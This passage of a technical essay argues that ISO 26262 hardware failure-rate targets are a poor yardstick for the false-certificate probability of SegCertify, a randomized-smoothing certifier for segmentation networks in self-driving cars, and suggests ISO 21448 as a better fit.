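### Hardware failure rates are a poor comparison

Supporters can also appeal to the probabilistic targets that safety engineers already use. ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour at its highest integrity level. As the previous section calculated, SegCertify could keep the chance of a false certificate below the same number with 155 samples per frame, at its usual radius and for one camera. However, the ISO target applies to random hardware failures, not false certificates.

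The hardware target limits failures that could violate a safety goal, for example by preventing the vehicle from braking. A false certificate overstates how much change a pixel's label can withstand. It could lead to an injury only if an attacker altered the frame by an amount between the true radius and the claimed one, the affected pixels mattered for driving, and the rest of the vehicle, including any other sensors, failed to detect the error. The rate of accidents from this cause should therefore be far lower than the rate of false certificates.

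Accidents can also happen when every certificate is true. In Fischer and colleagues' full-scale results, SegCertify certified the wrong class for about 1% of the pixels, or some 20,000 per image. A nearby pedestrian might cover 5,000. The certificates for these wrong labels could all be true, and reducing α would not remove any of the labels. The false-certificate rate therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate of dangerous failures.

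ISO 26262 also treats software differently from hardware. A hardware component can fail at random as it ages, so engineers can estimate a failure rate. Software faults are systematic, so the same conditions trigger them every time, and the standard relies on development and verification methods instead of a numerical failure rate. A network that mistakes people in a certain kind of clothing for background has a systematic fault. SegCertify's error is random only because the program draws random noise, so a hardware-style probability suits the sampling step but not the network's mistakes.

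The probability of a false certificate fits better under ISO 21448. A developer who sets a maximum incident rate could include false certificates as one small term in the estimate, alongside missed pedestrians, late answers and attacks larger than the radius. Those other terms are far harder to measure. A fleet would need to drive about 690 million hours without a dangerous failure to show by driving alone, with 99.9% confidence, that such failures occur less than once in 10⁸ hours. SegCertify can reach the same limit for false certificates by drawing 80 more samples per frame, because it generates the noise itself and can produce as much as the designers want.
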